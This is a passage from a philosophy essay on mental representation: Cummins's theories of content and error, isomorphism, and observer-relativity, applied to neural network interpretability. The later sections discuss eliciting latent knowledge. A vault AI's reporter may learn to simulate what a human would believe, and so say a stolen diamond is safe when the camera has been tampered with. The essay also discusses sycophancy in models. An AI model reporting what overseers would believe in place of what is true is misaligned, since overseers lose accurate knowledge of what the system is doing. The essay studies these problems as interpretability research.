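Cummins (1996), in *More about Error*, illustrates this with "schess". If the table means whatever the program's handling of it suggests, one could say that the program is playing a different game, schess, in which rejecting the king move was right, rather than making a mistake at chess. Any evidence that the program had misrepresented the board would then be better evidence that observers had misread its tables.

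A use theorist can reply that a word keeps its meaning when one speaker misuses it, because its meaning comes from proper use. Similarly, the good uses of a representation might fix its content, and the others would be errors. Cummins answers that this requires a way to identify the good uses without already knowing the content. They can't be the rational ones, because what it is rational for a system to do depends on what it can represent. They can't be the ones free from breakdowns and memory shortages, because most errors come from sound processes working on misleading information. They also can't be the ones evolution favoured, because evolution can favour a habit that includes mistakes. A trout that snaps at every dark speck may do better than a more careful one if enough specks are insects.

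The remaining option is to say that the program makes an error relative to chess but not relative to schess. "This, I blush to admit, was the route I took", Cummins writes of his 1989 book. He now objects that, on this option, the choice of interpretation, rather than the use, fixes the content.

The argument works well against theories on which every use of a representation helps fix its content. It is less decisive against a theory on which the general pattern of use fixes content, because a single use can depart from the pattern. To refute that theory, Cummins needs errors that affect every use of a representation, and he finds them in what he calls forced errors. An error is forced if the system's scheme of representation contains nothing that would be correct. If human vision can construct only Euclidean images, as Kant thought, and physical space isn't Euclidean, then every image is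 slightly wrong. The images then have no correct uses, so their Euclidean content can't come from correct use.

Cummins admits that the distinction makes little difference for simple machines such as the faulty adder. It matters when the same representations take part in many kinds of reasoning. If someone misleads Sherlock Holmes about the facts, Holmes may reason flawlessly and still name the wrong culprit. To help him, someone would have to correct his facts rather than teach him logic.

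### Content as shared structure

If use doesn't fix content, something about the representation itself has to. Cummins's answer is isomorphism, or sameness of structure, where a structure is a set of objects with relations among them. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, a dissertation that develops a similar theory, quotes his definition. A structure $R$ represents a structure $C$ if every object and every relation in $C$ has exactly one counterpart in $R$, and the relations carry over. If a relation $S$ holds among objects $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in $C$, then its counterpart $S'$ holds among their counterparts in $R$:

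$$S(c_1,\dots,c_n)\ \Rightarrow\ S'(c_1',\dots,c_n').$$

On a road map, for example, a line joins two dots if a road joins the two towns. A dot represents a town only because of its place in the map. Cummins holds that a mental map helps an animal get around because it matches the terrain, not the other way around.

Cummins's positive account of representation changed greatly between 1989 and 1996, though Johnson thinks it changed very little. There is some continuity, since Galileo's triangle already represented motion through shared structure in 1989. But the structure that mattered then belonged to a process. The display "5" on the scrambled adder stood for six because of the sums that produced it. In 1996 the structure belongs to the representation, and would be there even if nothing ever processed it. A lone digit has hardly any structure, so it now has hardly any content of its own.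 The carry state in column addition can still have the carry as its target, but its role in the process no longer gives it content.

Many of the features that researchers find in neural networks are single directions or units that become more or less active, like detectors. Millikan reports that Cummins thought detectors for quite different things might all just light up, and differ almost only in their targets. On Cummins's 1996 theory, a unit that becomes active for "John" would have almost no content, however good its label.

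### Too many isomorphisms

Structure is also very easy to share. We can pair each of the four pieces in P2 with any four teacups, one cup per piece, and say that one cup "guards" another whenever the first cup's piece guards the second cup's piece. The cups then have the structure of the endgame. Any two sets of the same size are isomorphic in this way if we can choose the relations freely, much as a rock goes through the steps of any computation if we can choose how to group its states.

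Cummins accepts that a representation represents everything isomorphic to it. Yates (2012), reviewing *The World in the Head*, a collection of Cummins's papers, explains that this doesn't worry Cummins because it looks like a problem only to people who confuse content with target. The program's table may match countless things, but it only has to match the one position the program applies it to.

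This reply is not enough, for a reason Millikan gives in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. The target determines what the table has to match, but not how to compare the two. P2 and P3 both contain four pieces. Under a suitable mapping, the table of P3 is isomorphic to P2, and under that mapping the program has made no error. Millikan asks what makes a structure a correct representation of the current chess position if it could represent any position under a suitable mapping.

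Millikan holds that the part of the system that uses a representation was designed, by evolution or learning, to read it according to a particular rule. Cummins's theory leaves this part out, so an upside-down map can be correct even if the system that relies on it breaks down as a result, which Millikan finds peculiar.

Johnson calls the difficulty the uniqueness problem and concedes that Johnson's own theory, structural semantics, also has it. That theory replaces isomorphism with homomorphism, a looser match in which several objects may share a counterpart. A looser match can only add to the things a state represents, so this change can't solve the problem by itself.

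Millikan also points out that Cummins's account of forced error already relies on schemes of representation. A scheme specifies which objects and relations count and what corresponds to what. When a honeybee dances to direct others to nectar, turning the dance by 20 degrees corresponds to turning the direction of the nectar by 20 degrees. A single dance has little relevant structure, and the match is between the whole range of dances and the whole range of directions. This is closer to what researchers find in many networks. In the network that adds modulo 113, the state for the number 50 is one point, and the circle appears only when the states for all the numbers are compared.

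Millikan has the stronger argument here, and Cummins has to give up the claim that use contributes nothing to content. Most of his 1996 theory of error survives, however. The way a system generally reads its states can fix the scheme. The scheme and the particular state together fix the content, and the occasion fixes the target. So the table means P3 because of how the program reads all its tables, and using it for P2 is an error. Even forced errors remain possible, since the visual system might process all its images by Euclidean rules although none of them was ever accurate.

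### Content that a system cannot yet use

*Representation and unexploited content*, which Cummins published with co-authors in 2006, argues that a representation can have content that its system cannot currently exploit, and that cognitive science needs a theory that allows for this. Cummins thus resisted the conclusion that a structure nothing reads represents nothing, which would seem to follow if a system's way of reading its states helps to fix their content. The paper argues against teleosemantics, the family of theories, including Millikan's, that base content on what representations or the mechanisms behind them are supposed to do.

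Galileo's geometry provides an example of unexploited content. When a body accelerates unevenly, one side of the triangle becomes a curve, but the area still represents the distance travelled. Cummins notes in *More about Error* that the geometry of the day had no way to compare such an area with others, so nobody could use what it represented. The areas kept the same meaning when people later learned to measure them. Unexploited content would also help explain some kinds of learning, in which a system gets better at a task by using what its representations already contained.

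The example is persuasive because people could already read the rest of the diagram, which settled what the awkward area stood for. If no later layer of a neural network uses a pattern, nothing settles the scheme for interpreting it, and the pattern also fails Harding's condition that the system use the information. So there is good reason to accept unexploited content in a state that the network partly uses, but much less reason to accept it in one that the network doesn't use at all.

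### A network that keeps track of a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from randomly generated games. The model never received a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves with very few mistakes.

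The researchers trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, and the best probes were wrong about roughly 2% of squares. They then altered the activations to match a board with one disc's colour flipped. The model's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board.

These probes had to be nonlinear. Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A disc that stays black then changes its label after every turn. Both labelling schemes describe the same board, but the player-relative scheme is much closer to the way the network encodes it. In 2024, Adam Karvonen found similar board states in a language model trained on records of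 human chess games, along with an estimate of how skilled the players were.

A network's representation of the board state has a lot of structure, so it suits Cummins's theory better than a single feature does. It can be wrong only if it has a target, and no programmer wrote a variable called CURRENT_POSITION into these networks to supply one.

The designers' intentions don't give the network's internal states a target. The Othello researchers built the network to predict moves, so its output has a target, a legal next move. They hoped to find a representation of the board inside, but they didn't assign a function to any internal state. Calling a state "the board" after a probe has found it doesn't give it the function of representing the board, just as the label "K-clubs" didn't make a useless data structure represent the king of clubs.

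The training objective looks more promising. It rewards only good predictions, but training presumably kept the weights that track the board because tracking the board improves predictions. The trout's difficulty returns, however, because useful states and accurate states can differ. Suppose that weak chess players often overlook a distant bishop. A network trained to predict their moves might do better with a board state that left the bishop out. By the standard of the training objective this would be an improvement, but as a representation of the board it would be a mistake. (The network could also keep an accurate board and allow for the player's weakness separately, and the estimate of skill that Karvonen found could help it to do so.)

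That leaves downstream use, or what later layers do with the state. In the Othello network, they use it to compute which moves are legal, which depends on the current board. According to Yates, Cummins defines an intender's function in terms of this kind of use, without appeal to history. A mechanism has the function of representing something if its capacity to represent that thing figures in a functional explanation of what the larger system can do. The best explanation of how the network predicts legal moves includes a capacity to keep track of the current board, so the target is the current board, as determined by the moves played so far.

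This is the best of the three candidates, and it connects the 1996 theory of error to the 1975 theory of functions. But a claim about the target is only as well supported as the functional analysis behind it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argued that the network computes the state of each square through many separate local rules rather than a general procedure for updating the board. If so, it may have many small intenders, each responsible for one or a few squares. Cummins allows for this, since he thought a visual system might contain smaller intenders for edges and corners. The target also depends on which capacity one is explaining. Someone explaining how the chess network imitates weak players might take the target to be the board as the player sees it, and the missing bishop would then not be an error.

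### A wrong board and a right board wrongly used

Suppose the Othello network assigns almost no probability to a legal move. It is Black's turn, and four adjacent squares in a line hold a black disc, then two white discs, and the last square is empty. Black can play in the empty square because this would trap the two white discs, and no other line makes the move legal. There are at least three possible explanations for the low probability.

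| What the internal state shows | What has gone wrong | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| black, white, black, empty; every other square is right | the network has misrepresented one disc | changing that disc to white |
| black, white, black, empty; the whole board is as it was one move ago | the network is using an accurate board for the wrong moment | supplying the current board |
| black, white, white, empty; every other square is right | later layers have misapplied the rules | changing how those layers work |

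In the top row of the table, the later layers correctly reject the move given their input, which has no white disc next to the empty square to trap. In the middle row, White's last move turned the third disc from black to white, but the network's state has not been updated. The state is true of the position before that move, as the student's answer was true of reading, but that position isn't the target. A probe that examined only these four squares could not distinguish this case from a single wrong disc. The bottom row describes a mistake in reasoning from a correct board.

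The network's output is the same in all three cases. If each state meant whatever would make the network's next step correct, none of the cases would involve a mistake, and the network would be playing some other game perfectly. To tell the cases apart, researchers need a board-reading scheme they have established on other positions, and a target that doesn't change when the network gets a position wrong.

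An intervention can then test the diagnosis. If the network has misrepresented the third disc, changing it to white in the internal state should restore the missing move and change the predictions for other moves whose legality depends on that disc. If only the missing move becomes more likely, the researchers have probably found a way to promote that move, and the disc may have had nothing to do with the error.

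## Does content depend on the observer?

To find that the Othello network has one disc wrong, a researcher has to read its internal states by some scheme, and the researcher chose the scheme. A sceptic could say that the mistaken disc belongs to the reading and not to the network. Cummins's 1989 theory invites this suspicion more than most, because it defines content through interpretation, and interpreting is something people do. As an argument, the charge runs:

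1. A state has content only under an interpretation.
2. If one interpretation fits a system, many do.
3. Only the interests of an interpreter select one of them.
4. So content is in the eye of the interpreter.

### Who holds the premises

Cummins accepts the first two premises. In the chapter after *Interpretational Semantics*, he writes that meanings "just are what interpretations provide". He also holds that a system with one successful interpretation always has others. In one of his examples, Gödel numbering gives every expression its own code number. Suppose the code for "2, 3" is 600 and the code for "5" is 40. A machine that adds 2 and 3 to get 5 then also simulates a function that takes 600 to 40. Hardly anyone would want to compute this function, but the machine simulates it as well as it simulates addition.

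John Searle is the best-known defender of the third premise. A stone has its mass whether or not anyone observes it, but it is a paperweight only because someone uses it as one. Searle calls features like being a paperweight observer-relative. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he held that all functions are observer-relative, even biological ones. The heart pumps blood whatever we value, but pumping is its function only because we value survival. He had already said the same about computation, arguing that even the wall behind him could be described as running a word processor. On his view, nothing in physics makes a state a symbol, so someone has to treat it as one.

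Searle thinks people's thoughts have meaning independently of any observer, unlike a calculator's display, which gets its meaning from people. Searle (2002) contrasts programs, which are purely formal, with minds, which have "intrinsic mental content". In his Chinese Room argument, someone follows every step of a program for understanding Chinese and still doesn't understand a word.

John Haugeland drew a similar distinction in 1985, in a passage that Cummins quotes in *Mental Representation and Meaning*. The sound "horse" means a certain animal only because English speakers mean that by it, so its meaning is derived. Thoughts can't get their meaning this way, because the explanation would be circular, so they must have original meaning, which needs a separate explanation. Cummins connects this with theories of language that go back to Paul Grice, in which a speaker means something by a sound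 because of what the speaker intends to communicate, and the sound has a regular meaning because speakers share a convention for using it.

Steven Horst takes the point about convention furthest, arguing in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (1996) that even the characters that make up symbols are essentially conventional. If so, a theory that explains thought by symbols in the head presupposes thought, because conventions depend on people who already think. Horst concludes that symbolic representation can't explain why mental states have meaning.

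Most of these arguments were not aimed at Cummins. Haugeland was writing four years before Cummins published his theory, and Searle was attacking the idea that a mind is a program. Horst mainly opposed Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, but he wrote the sixth chapter of his book to answer criticisms from Cummins, who had read three drafts. Cummins's theory requires that symbols can have meaning without convention, and the chapter rejects this. Morris argued with Cummins by name, most recently in *Beyond interpretation* (Morris 1992), a reply to Cummins's response. Their dispute about how to sort states into meaningful types bears on only part of the charge.

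Cummins himself comes close to saying that content depends on the observer. After failing to define direct interpretation, he admits in *Interpretational Semantics* that it has begun to look like "a rather subjective and relativistic affair".

### Three claims in one

The conclusion that content is in the eye of the interpreter could mean that content is relational, that it is not unique, or that it exists only because someone interprets the system. To separate these claims, suppose that archaeologists dig up the adding machine with four buttons and a scrambled display, and that nobody alive knows how to read it.

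Content is relational if a state has it only in relation to something else. The buried machine's content is relational because its display "9" stands for four only relative to addition and a particular mapping. But a relation can hold without an observer, as a key at the bottom of a lake still fits its lock.

Content is not unique if several interpretations succeed. If an adding machine's buttons are unlabelled, an observer can read them as 0, 1, 2 and 3 or in reverse order, and the machine adds either way. Both readings work even before anyone digs up the machine, so the observer has to choose between them but doesn't create them.

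A different claim is that content exists only because someone interprets. This implies that the machine began to represent numbers when the archaeologists worked out how to read it, and would stop if they forgot. But the archaeologists could get the reading wrong. If they decided that "9" stood for five, they would discover their mistake as soon as they entered 2 and 2 and the machine displayed "9". Their decision couldn't make the reading correct, so whatever makes a reading correct was there before they arrived.

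Someone who agrees with Haugeland could object that the machine's makers gave the display its meaning, and that the archaeologists only recovered it. This objection wouldn't apply to an identical machine that formed by chance. "9" would still appear after 2 and 2, and the mapping onto addition would still succeed. On Cummins's theory, this machine would represent numbers, whereas on a theory based on makers' and users' intentions, it would represent nothing. The example shows that the mapping doesn't depend on anyone, but it can't show that such a mapping is enough for content.

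A trained network is more like the machine that formed by chance. The words it produces have derived meaning, because English speakers mean things by them. But nobody means anything by the activations in its middle layers, so any content they have must come from something other than people's intentions. This need not make them like human thoughts. *Mental Representation and Meaning* mentions philosophers, including Ned Block and Millikan, who think that representation is basically the same inside and outside the mind, and that neither kind depends on the other.

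### A mapping that nobody has drawn

Cummins's most direct answer to the charge that content depends on the observer is that successful representation requires no "further fact" beyond successful simulation. The condition for being an adder involves a machine, a function and a mapping, but no interpreter. A mathematical mapping is a pairing of items that exists whether or not anyone has written it down.

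Cummins could hardly have meant that interpretation is an act, because he rejects other theories for depending on an observer. *Meaning and Mental Representation* uses a cartoon cat to argue against the theory that representations resemble their objects. The drawing can't be furry but can look furry to us, so the resemblance depends on how we perceive it. A theory of mental content can't rely on perceived resemblance, because perceiving a resemblance is already a mental state with content. Cummins objects in the same way to theories based on intended use. People don't use mental representations to communicate, so some part of the mind would have to use them, and that part would need its own intentions. Both objections would apply to his own theory if it needed someone to do the interpreting.

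Daniel Dennett faces this problem more directly, because he holds that we attribute beliefs to a system when doing so is useful to us. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses a worry Williams raised about this view in 2020. If what someone believes depends on an interpreter's projects and beliefs, then the interpreter's beliefs must depend on another interpreter, and so on. Williams calls this "a morass of circularities". Cummins avoids it because he uses a mapping in place of an interpreter, and a mapping has no projects or beliefs.

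The same paper separates two questions. Donald Davidson asked what evidence would enable an observer to interpret a stranger's speech, while David Lewis asked how the physical facts determine what a person thinks and means. An answer to Lewis's question doesn't have to mention what any observer could find out. Bees, for example, perceive ultraviolet colours even though people can't see them. Cummins's theory answers a question like Lewis's, so the archaeologists' ignorance doesn't affect what the machine represents.

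This reply refutes the claim that content exists only because someone interprets, at least for content in Cummins's sense. But it doesn't limit the number of interpretations, because the mapping from a rock to the steps of a computation also exists whether or not anyone has drawn it. To exclude that mapping, Cummins needs the notion of direct interpretation, which he feared was subjective. Later work on networks helps him here, because the results of the comparison with untrained networks and the deletion test don't depend on anyone's opinion.

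### Cheap content

Cummins calls the contents in his 1989 theory cheap, because every successful interpretation supplies its own, but he thinks they still explain what they should. A shopkeeper who asks why a machine always gives the right total needs the mapping from displays to numbers. Under another mapping, the machine simulates a function on Gödel numbers, but this doesn't make the shopkeeper's explanation less true. The second mapping would explain why the machine was suitable for a logician who wanted to compute that function.

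The third premise is therefore partly right. An observer's interests determine which interpretation they use, just as they determine which question they ask. The shopkeeper and the logician both get true answers, but their asking doesn't make those answers true, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Content that is so easy to assign can't explain why a thought is about one thing rather than another. Someone thinking about a cat doesn't seem to be also thinking about a code number for "cat", and this doesn't seem to depend on what psychologists want to explain. Cummins saw this and denied that his theory was about thoughts. *Interpretational Semantics* says that the meaning a computational theory needs is not the content of thoughts "anymore than entropy is history". The tenth chapter of the 1989 book, "Interpretation and the Reality of Content", discusses how the two are related. In advance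 of the chapter, Cummins says that it is a mistake to treat representation as a by-product of having beliefs and desires. A calculator, for example, represents numbers without believing anything. He also says that anyone who accepts his account will find it very hard to reduce the contents of beliefs to what data structures represent.

Including a person's surroundings in the interpretation doesn't make content unique, just as it didn't for the robot that picks up rubbish. Cummins adds that the proposal assumes there is one best way to describe the surroundings. Mechanics and thermodynamics can each describe an organism and its environment in the same terms, but neither has a term for cats or shirts.

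So this reply protects explanations of what a system can do, but leaves thought for another theory. That limitation is reasonable in an account of adding machines, but more serious for anyone who wants to infer a network's beliefs from its representations.

### Content without users

In 1996 Cummins went further and made content independent of use as well as of interpreters, so on that theory content exists whether or not anyone interprets it. Contents are still just as easy to come by, though, and the observer still affects what counts as an error. Error depends on the target, and the target depends on which capacity the observer is explaining, as with the chess network that leaves out a distant bishop.

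### Ramsey's defence

William Ramsey used Cummins's method to ask when a state deserves to be called a representation. *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, quotes Cummins's advice to begin with the explanatory role that a scientific framework gives to representation. Ramsey adds that representation might have no role in some frameworks, a possibility Cummins had not mentioned. He compares representation in such frameworks to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, a rotating sphere kept the stars in their relative positions as they circled the Earth. In Copernicus's system, the Earth rotates instead, so the stars no longer needed a sphere, but Copernicus kept it. Ramsey thinks that many newer theories of the mind have kept representations in the same way, and that the word often means little more than an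 internal state that has effects.

Ramsey sets out a "job description" that a state must meet to count as a representation. Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered* that a mental representation must be capable of having original content, must interact causally with other states, and must do its work as a representation, which means that its content has to matter to how the system operates or to the best explanation of how it operates. A gun's firing pin reliably connects the pulling of the trigger with the shot, and gunmakers put it there for that reason, but nobody needs to say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks the same is true of a cell that fires when an edge appears in the visual field, because its reliable response to edges explains what it does and calling it a representation adds nothing to that explanation.

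In *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*, Ramsey (2009) argues that two notions pass the test. One concerns inputs and outputs. If a machine multiplies by repeated addition, some part of it must add, and that part's inputs and outputs must stand for numbers. The other notion, which is close to Cummins's s-representation, concerns data structures that serve as elements of a model or simulation.

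Internal models can be defended against the charge of observer-relativity because the system itself depends on them. A robot might plan each route on an internal map before it moves. If the map shows a doorway where the building has a wall, the robot will drive into the wall. How well the map matches the building explains both the successful journeys and the collision, even if nobody is watching. Searle's paperweight is different, because without people there is nothing for it to do as a paperweight. In *Representation in classical computational theories*, Ramsey also traces Searle's scepticism to the assumption that computational symbols must do everything ordinary beliefs do before they can count as representations. Cummins had rejected the same assumption.

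The defence doesn't adequately explain what determines a model's content. Ramsey says that a model gets its content by sharing structure with its target, and Sprevak raises three objections. First, sharing structure is symmetrical, so it can't by itself explain why a map represents a country but the country doesn't represent the map. Second, shared structure is too common. The letters of Sprevak's car registration have the same structure as the letters of his dog's name, but neither represents the other. Third, the requirement is too demanding, because a crude map of the United Kingdom can represent the country without matching its structure. Sprevak concludes that Ramsey has confused the question of whether the robot uses its map as a substitute for the building with the question of what gives the map its content. The robot's success may show that it uses the map this way, but the map might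 still get its content from causes or history.

Ramsey draws a similar distinction in the discussion below *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a review by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Ramsey says that philosophers have worried too much about what determines a representation's content and too little about what makes something function as a representation. Piccinini doubts that the notion of a model can stand alone, and thinks it needs support from the reliable responses that Ramsey rejects. Artiga (2026) is more pessimistic. Philosophers have hoped that structural representation would both answer those who deny that representations explain anything and exclude trivial cases. Artiga distinguishes several ways of understanding structural representation and doubts that any of them can do this.

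Sprevak's point about the two questions seems right, and it makes the defence more useful for networks. Ramsey associated models with conventional programs and suggested that networks mostly contain states like firing pins, but he made this conditional on the results of future research. The Othello network's board state is much like a model, since later layers use it to predict moves. A unit that only makes the word "John" more likely is closer to a firing pin. So Ramsey gives an objective reason to treat some internal states as representations, but a researcher still has to choose an interpretation to say what they represent.

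### What the researcher chooses

A claim about what a network's states represent depends on at least four choices. The researcher chooses a capacity, a set of inputs, a class of permitted maps and a level of tolerated error. Let $f$ be the function that defines the capacity, $D$ the set of inputs, $M$ the class of maps and $\varepsilon$ the highest acceptable share of errors. If $g$ is the function from the network's inputs to its outputs, the claim is that some map $I$ in $M$ satisfies

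$$\frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ in } D \text{ with } I(g(x)) \neq f(I(x))}{\text{number of inputs in } D} \le \varepsilon.$$

This is Cummins's Tower Bridge picture, except that it allows for mistakes. For a state in the middle of the calculation, we would also count cases that involve interventions.

The faulty adder gets one of its sixteen sums wrong. If $f$ is addition, the adder's error is 1/16, or 6.25%, so it counts as an adder at a tolerance of 10% but not at 5%. If $f$ is the function that differs from addition only in taking 2 and 2 to 5, the error is zero. These results don't conflict, because they follow from different choices of $f$ and tolerance, and none of them depends on anyone's opinion.

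| Choice | Once fixed, does the network settle the claim? | Does anything besides interest fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| capacity | yes, if someone can state it exactly | a little: the network must have the capacity |
| permitted maps | yes, though a search may miss a map that exists | a good deal: how later layers read the state, and how the maps do on untrained networks |
| tolerated error | yes | partly: how well rival explanations do |
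| inputs | yes, but only for those inputs | partly: a wider range can refute a claim based on a narrower one |

The observer's interests have the most influence on which capacity gets explained. For an animal, its own interests may settle the choice instead. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* points out that a lion's interests differ from ours, and that the right interpretation of a lion should follow the lion's interests. An adding machine has no interests. A language model's training rewarded it for predicting text, but that capacity is too broad to determine whether a researcher should study its addition or its imitation of weak chess players. The researcher has to choose, but choosing a capacity doesn't mean the network has it. The smallest Pythia models, for example, never learned to complete the sentences with two names, so they have no such capacity to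 explain.

The choice of maps depends less on the researcher's interests. The way later layers read a state favours linear maps, and if a class of maps succeeds on an untrained network, that counts against it, whatever the researcher hoped to find. The researcher still has some freedom. For example, an adding machine's states can be read as the usual numbers or as twice those numbers, but the choice doesn't change the account of how the machine works.

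How much error is tolerable depends on the purpose of the reading, more than published figures suggest. The best probes of the Othello network misread about 2% of squares, or a little more than one of the 64 squares per position. That hardly matters for judging whether the network keeps track of the board, but it matters a great deal if a researcher thinks the network has a single disc wrong, because the probe may have misread that disc. Researchers can avoid setting a limit on error by reporting the error itself or by comparing explanations. Zhong and colleagues, for example, preferred the Pizza formula for one of their networks because it fitted the scores much better than the Clock formula did.

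The choice of inputs can make a false interpretation look true. Suppose the archaeologists have an ordinary adding machine and try only 0 and 0, which gives 0, and 2 and 2, which gives 4. Both results are also the products of the inputs, so these tests fit multiplication as well as addition. No other pair of whole numbers has the same sum and product, so testing any other pair would show that the machine doesn't multiply. A perfect match on a wide range of inputs guarantees a perfect match on every narrower range within it, but not the other way round. Researchers therefore have a reason to prefer the wider range, whatever they want to find. In the network that adds modulo 113, they could test every sum. They can't test a language model on every possible prompt, so someone must decide which prompts to include.

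That decision could lead the developer and the auditor of the AI system that guards a diamond to different interpretations. Suppose the developer tests an internal state only on sequences of actions that leave the camera alone, and concludes that it represents the diamond's being in the vault. On those sequences, the diamond is in the vault exactly when the camera shows it there, so the state might equally represent what the camera shows. The auditor adds sequences in which the system puts a picture in front of the camera and someone removes the diamond. If the state stays the same as when the diamond was safe, it was tracking the picture. The auditor chose these cases out of an interest in tampering, but the developer will get the same result by running them.

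## From represented content to what a model knows

Suppose the developer and the auditor now agree that one of the system's internal states tracks the diamond in the vault and another tracks whether anything covers the camera. Cummins's theory of content in *Interpretational Semantics* doesn't let us conclude from this that the system knows when someone has tampered with the camera. The theory applies equally to calculators, which represent numbers without believing anything about them.

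### From representation to belief

In his 1996 book, Cummins explains belief in two steps. The system first applies a representation to a target, for instance by storing a table of a chess position where it keeps the current position. The resulting application then functions as a belief if the system can reason from it and drops it when contrary evidence turns up, or as a desire if it helps set the system's goals.

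His example of the first step is a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings. The bell activates a representation of food. If the target is whatever is about to arrive, the dog has made no mistake, but if the target is the sound it is hearing, the dog has mistaken a bell for food. Even a perfect reading of the content, "food", would not distinguish these cases.

### Acting on a fact that nothing represents

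A system can also use a fact without representing it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts with Dennett's anecdote about a designer who complained that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program contained no explicit statement of this. Cummins calls information inexplicit if a system has it but contains no symbol with that content.

Sometimes the information lies in the order of the steps. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Once it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if its memory contains no record of this. The information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions that list only left and right turns can lead you to a house, but you can't work out where the house is without following them on the ground or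 on a map.

The most important case is a rule that the system executes. Suppose the chess program contains an instruction to bring out the queen early. Cummins argues that the programmer believed this was good chess, but the machine merely obeys the instruction, as a rubber band obeys the rule "if pulled, stretch". The machine can't use the instruction as a premise or weigh evidence against it. It does represent the positions of the pieces, because other instructions make it build and store a description of the board.

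The small network that adds modulo 113 also has inexplicit information. Its answers wrap round after 112, and it represents numbers as positions on circles whose spacing depends on 113, but in Nanda and colleagues' analysis no activation stands for 113 itself. A probe could not find the modulus, because a probe learns to separate inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it, and the modulus is the same for every input. Someone could still work it out from the weights or the answers.

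This matters more when the missing representation concerns a model's behavior. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a feature that is active when Claude 3 Sonnet is sycophantic, and points out that a model can be sycophantic without the concept of sycophancy. Training might simply have made agreeable words more likely. An auditor who searched such a model for the goal of pleasing users would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model isn't sycophantic.

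A probe can also make inexplicit information look explicit. A probe of the circuit program could decode "the power supply works" from the step the program has reached, although the program has not stored that premise. To tell the difference, a researcher has to test whether other processes can use the information as a premise.

Facts that a language model learns from text are harder to classify. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit did more than make the model produce "Rome" after certain words, but it did not give the model a belief it could use wherever the fact was relevant.

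### The translator and the simulator

Christiano and colleagues assume that the vault's AI system represents the tampering. In their test case, the predictor of the camera's picture is a network of variables linked by probabilities, and the probabilities it assigns to some variables reflect the tampering. A predictor that had only learned which pictures follow which actions might have no such variables to translate.

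They then consider training a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers for situations they can judge. This training could produce two quite different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the opening video, the actions and the predicted picture, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

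Suppose that people can judge the first three cases in this table, and that only those cases are in the training data.

| What happens | Predicted picture | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond safe, lens clear | diamond on its stand | yes | yes |
| diamond stolen, lens clear | empty stand | no | no |
| diamond stolen, crooked photo over the lens | crooked photo | no | no |
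| diamond stolen, well-fitted photo over the lens | diamond on its stand | no | yes |

Both reporters get every training question right, even though the data include an obvious case of tampering. They disagree only about the well-fitted photo, the case that matters. If a labeller made even one mistake, training would favour the simulator because it would copy the mistake.

Better labels rule out some reporters that simulate an observer, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, and then supplies the true answers. A reporter that simulated the second person would get some of these answers wrong. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checked for every trick the operator could have thought of, would still fit all the data. It could then fail when the AI system used a trick that no person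 would think of.

In Cummins's terms, the two reporters are rival interpretations, since each maps the predictor's states to claims about the diamond. He would ask which one helps explain what the predictor can do. Suppose one state, $D$, records whether the diamond is on its stand, and another, $P$, records what is over the lens. The predictor outputs the photo if there is one, and otherwise whatever $D$ implies. When the well-fitted photo is over the lens, $D$ is "gone" but the predicted picture shows a diamond.

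Suppose a researcher changes $P$ to "clear" and leaves $D$ alone. The predictor outputs an empty stand. The translator's reading explains this, because the diamond was already gone and the photo hid its absence. On the simulator's reading, the diamond was there until someone cleared the lens. The simulator's answer also plays no part in the prediction, because the simulator starts from the finished picture and adds its own model of a human viewer, whereas Cummins wanted the system itself to do that kind of work.

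So explaining the predictions favours the translator here, but only because the example gives the predictor a separate state for the diamond. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify precisely what the translation should do or say why such a translation should exist. If a predictor divided up the world very differently from people, there might be no simple combination of its states that meant "the diamond is in the vault".

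A predictor that has learned about people might also represent what a guard would believe, and use it to predict whether the guard will raise the alarm. Then "the diamond is there" would be a correct reading of one state and "the diamond is gone" a correct reading of another. Explanation would support both readings, but the first state is about the guard's belief and the second is about the diamond. An honest reporter has to use the second state when someone asks about the diamond.

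Training rewards answers and not explanations, so a good reason to prefer the translator doesn't make training produce it. One possible remedy is to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a viewer would consider possible. Its answers depend on the state but don't report anything the state represents.

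### Chalmers's proposal to log a model's thoughts

Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers should look for propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, as well as concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the full proposition isn't enough, because a model that represents lenders often refusing loans to a certain group might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

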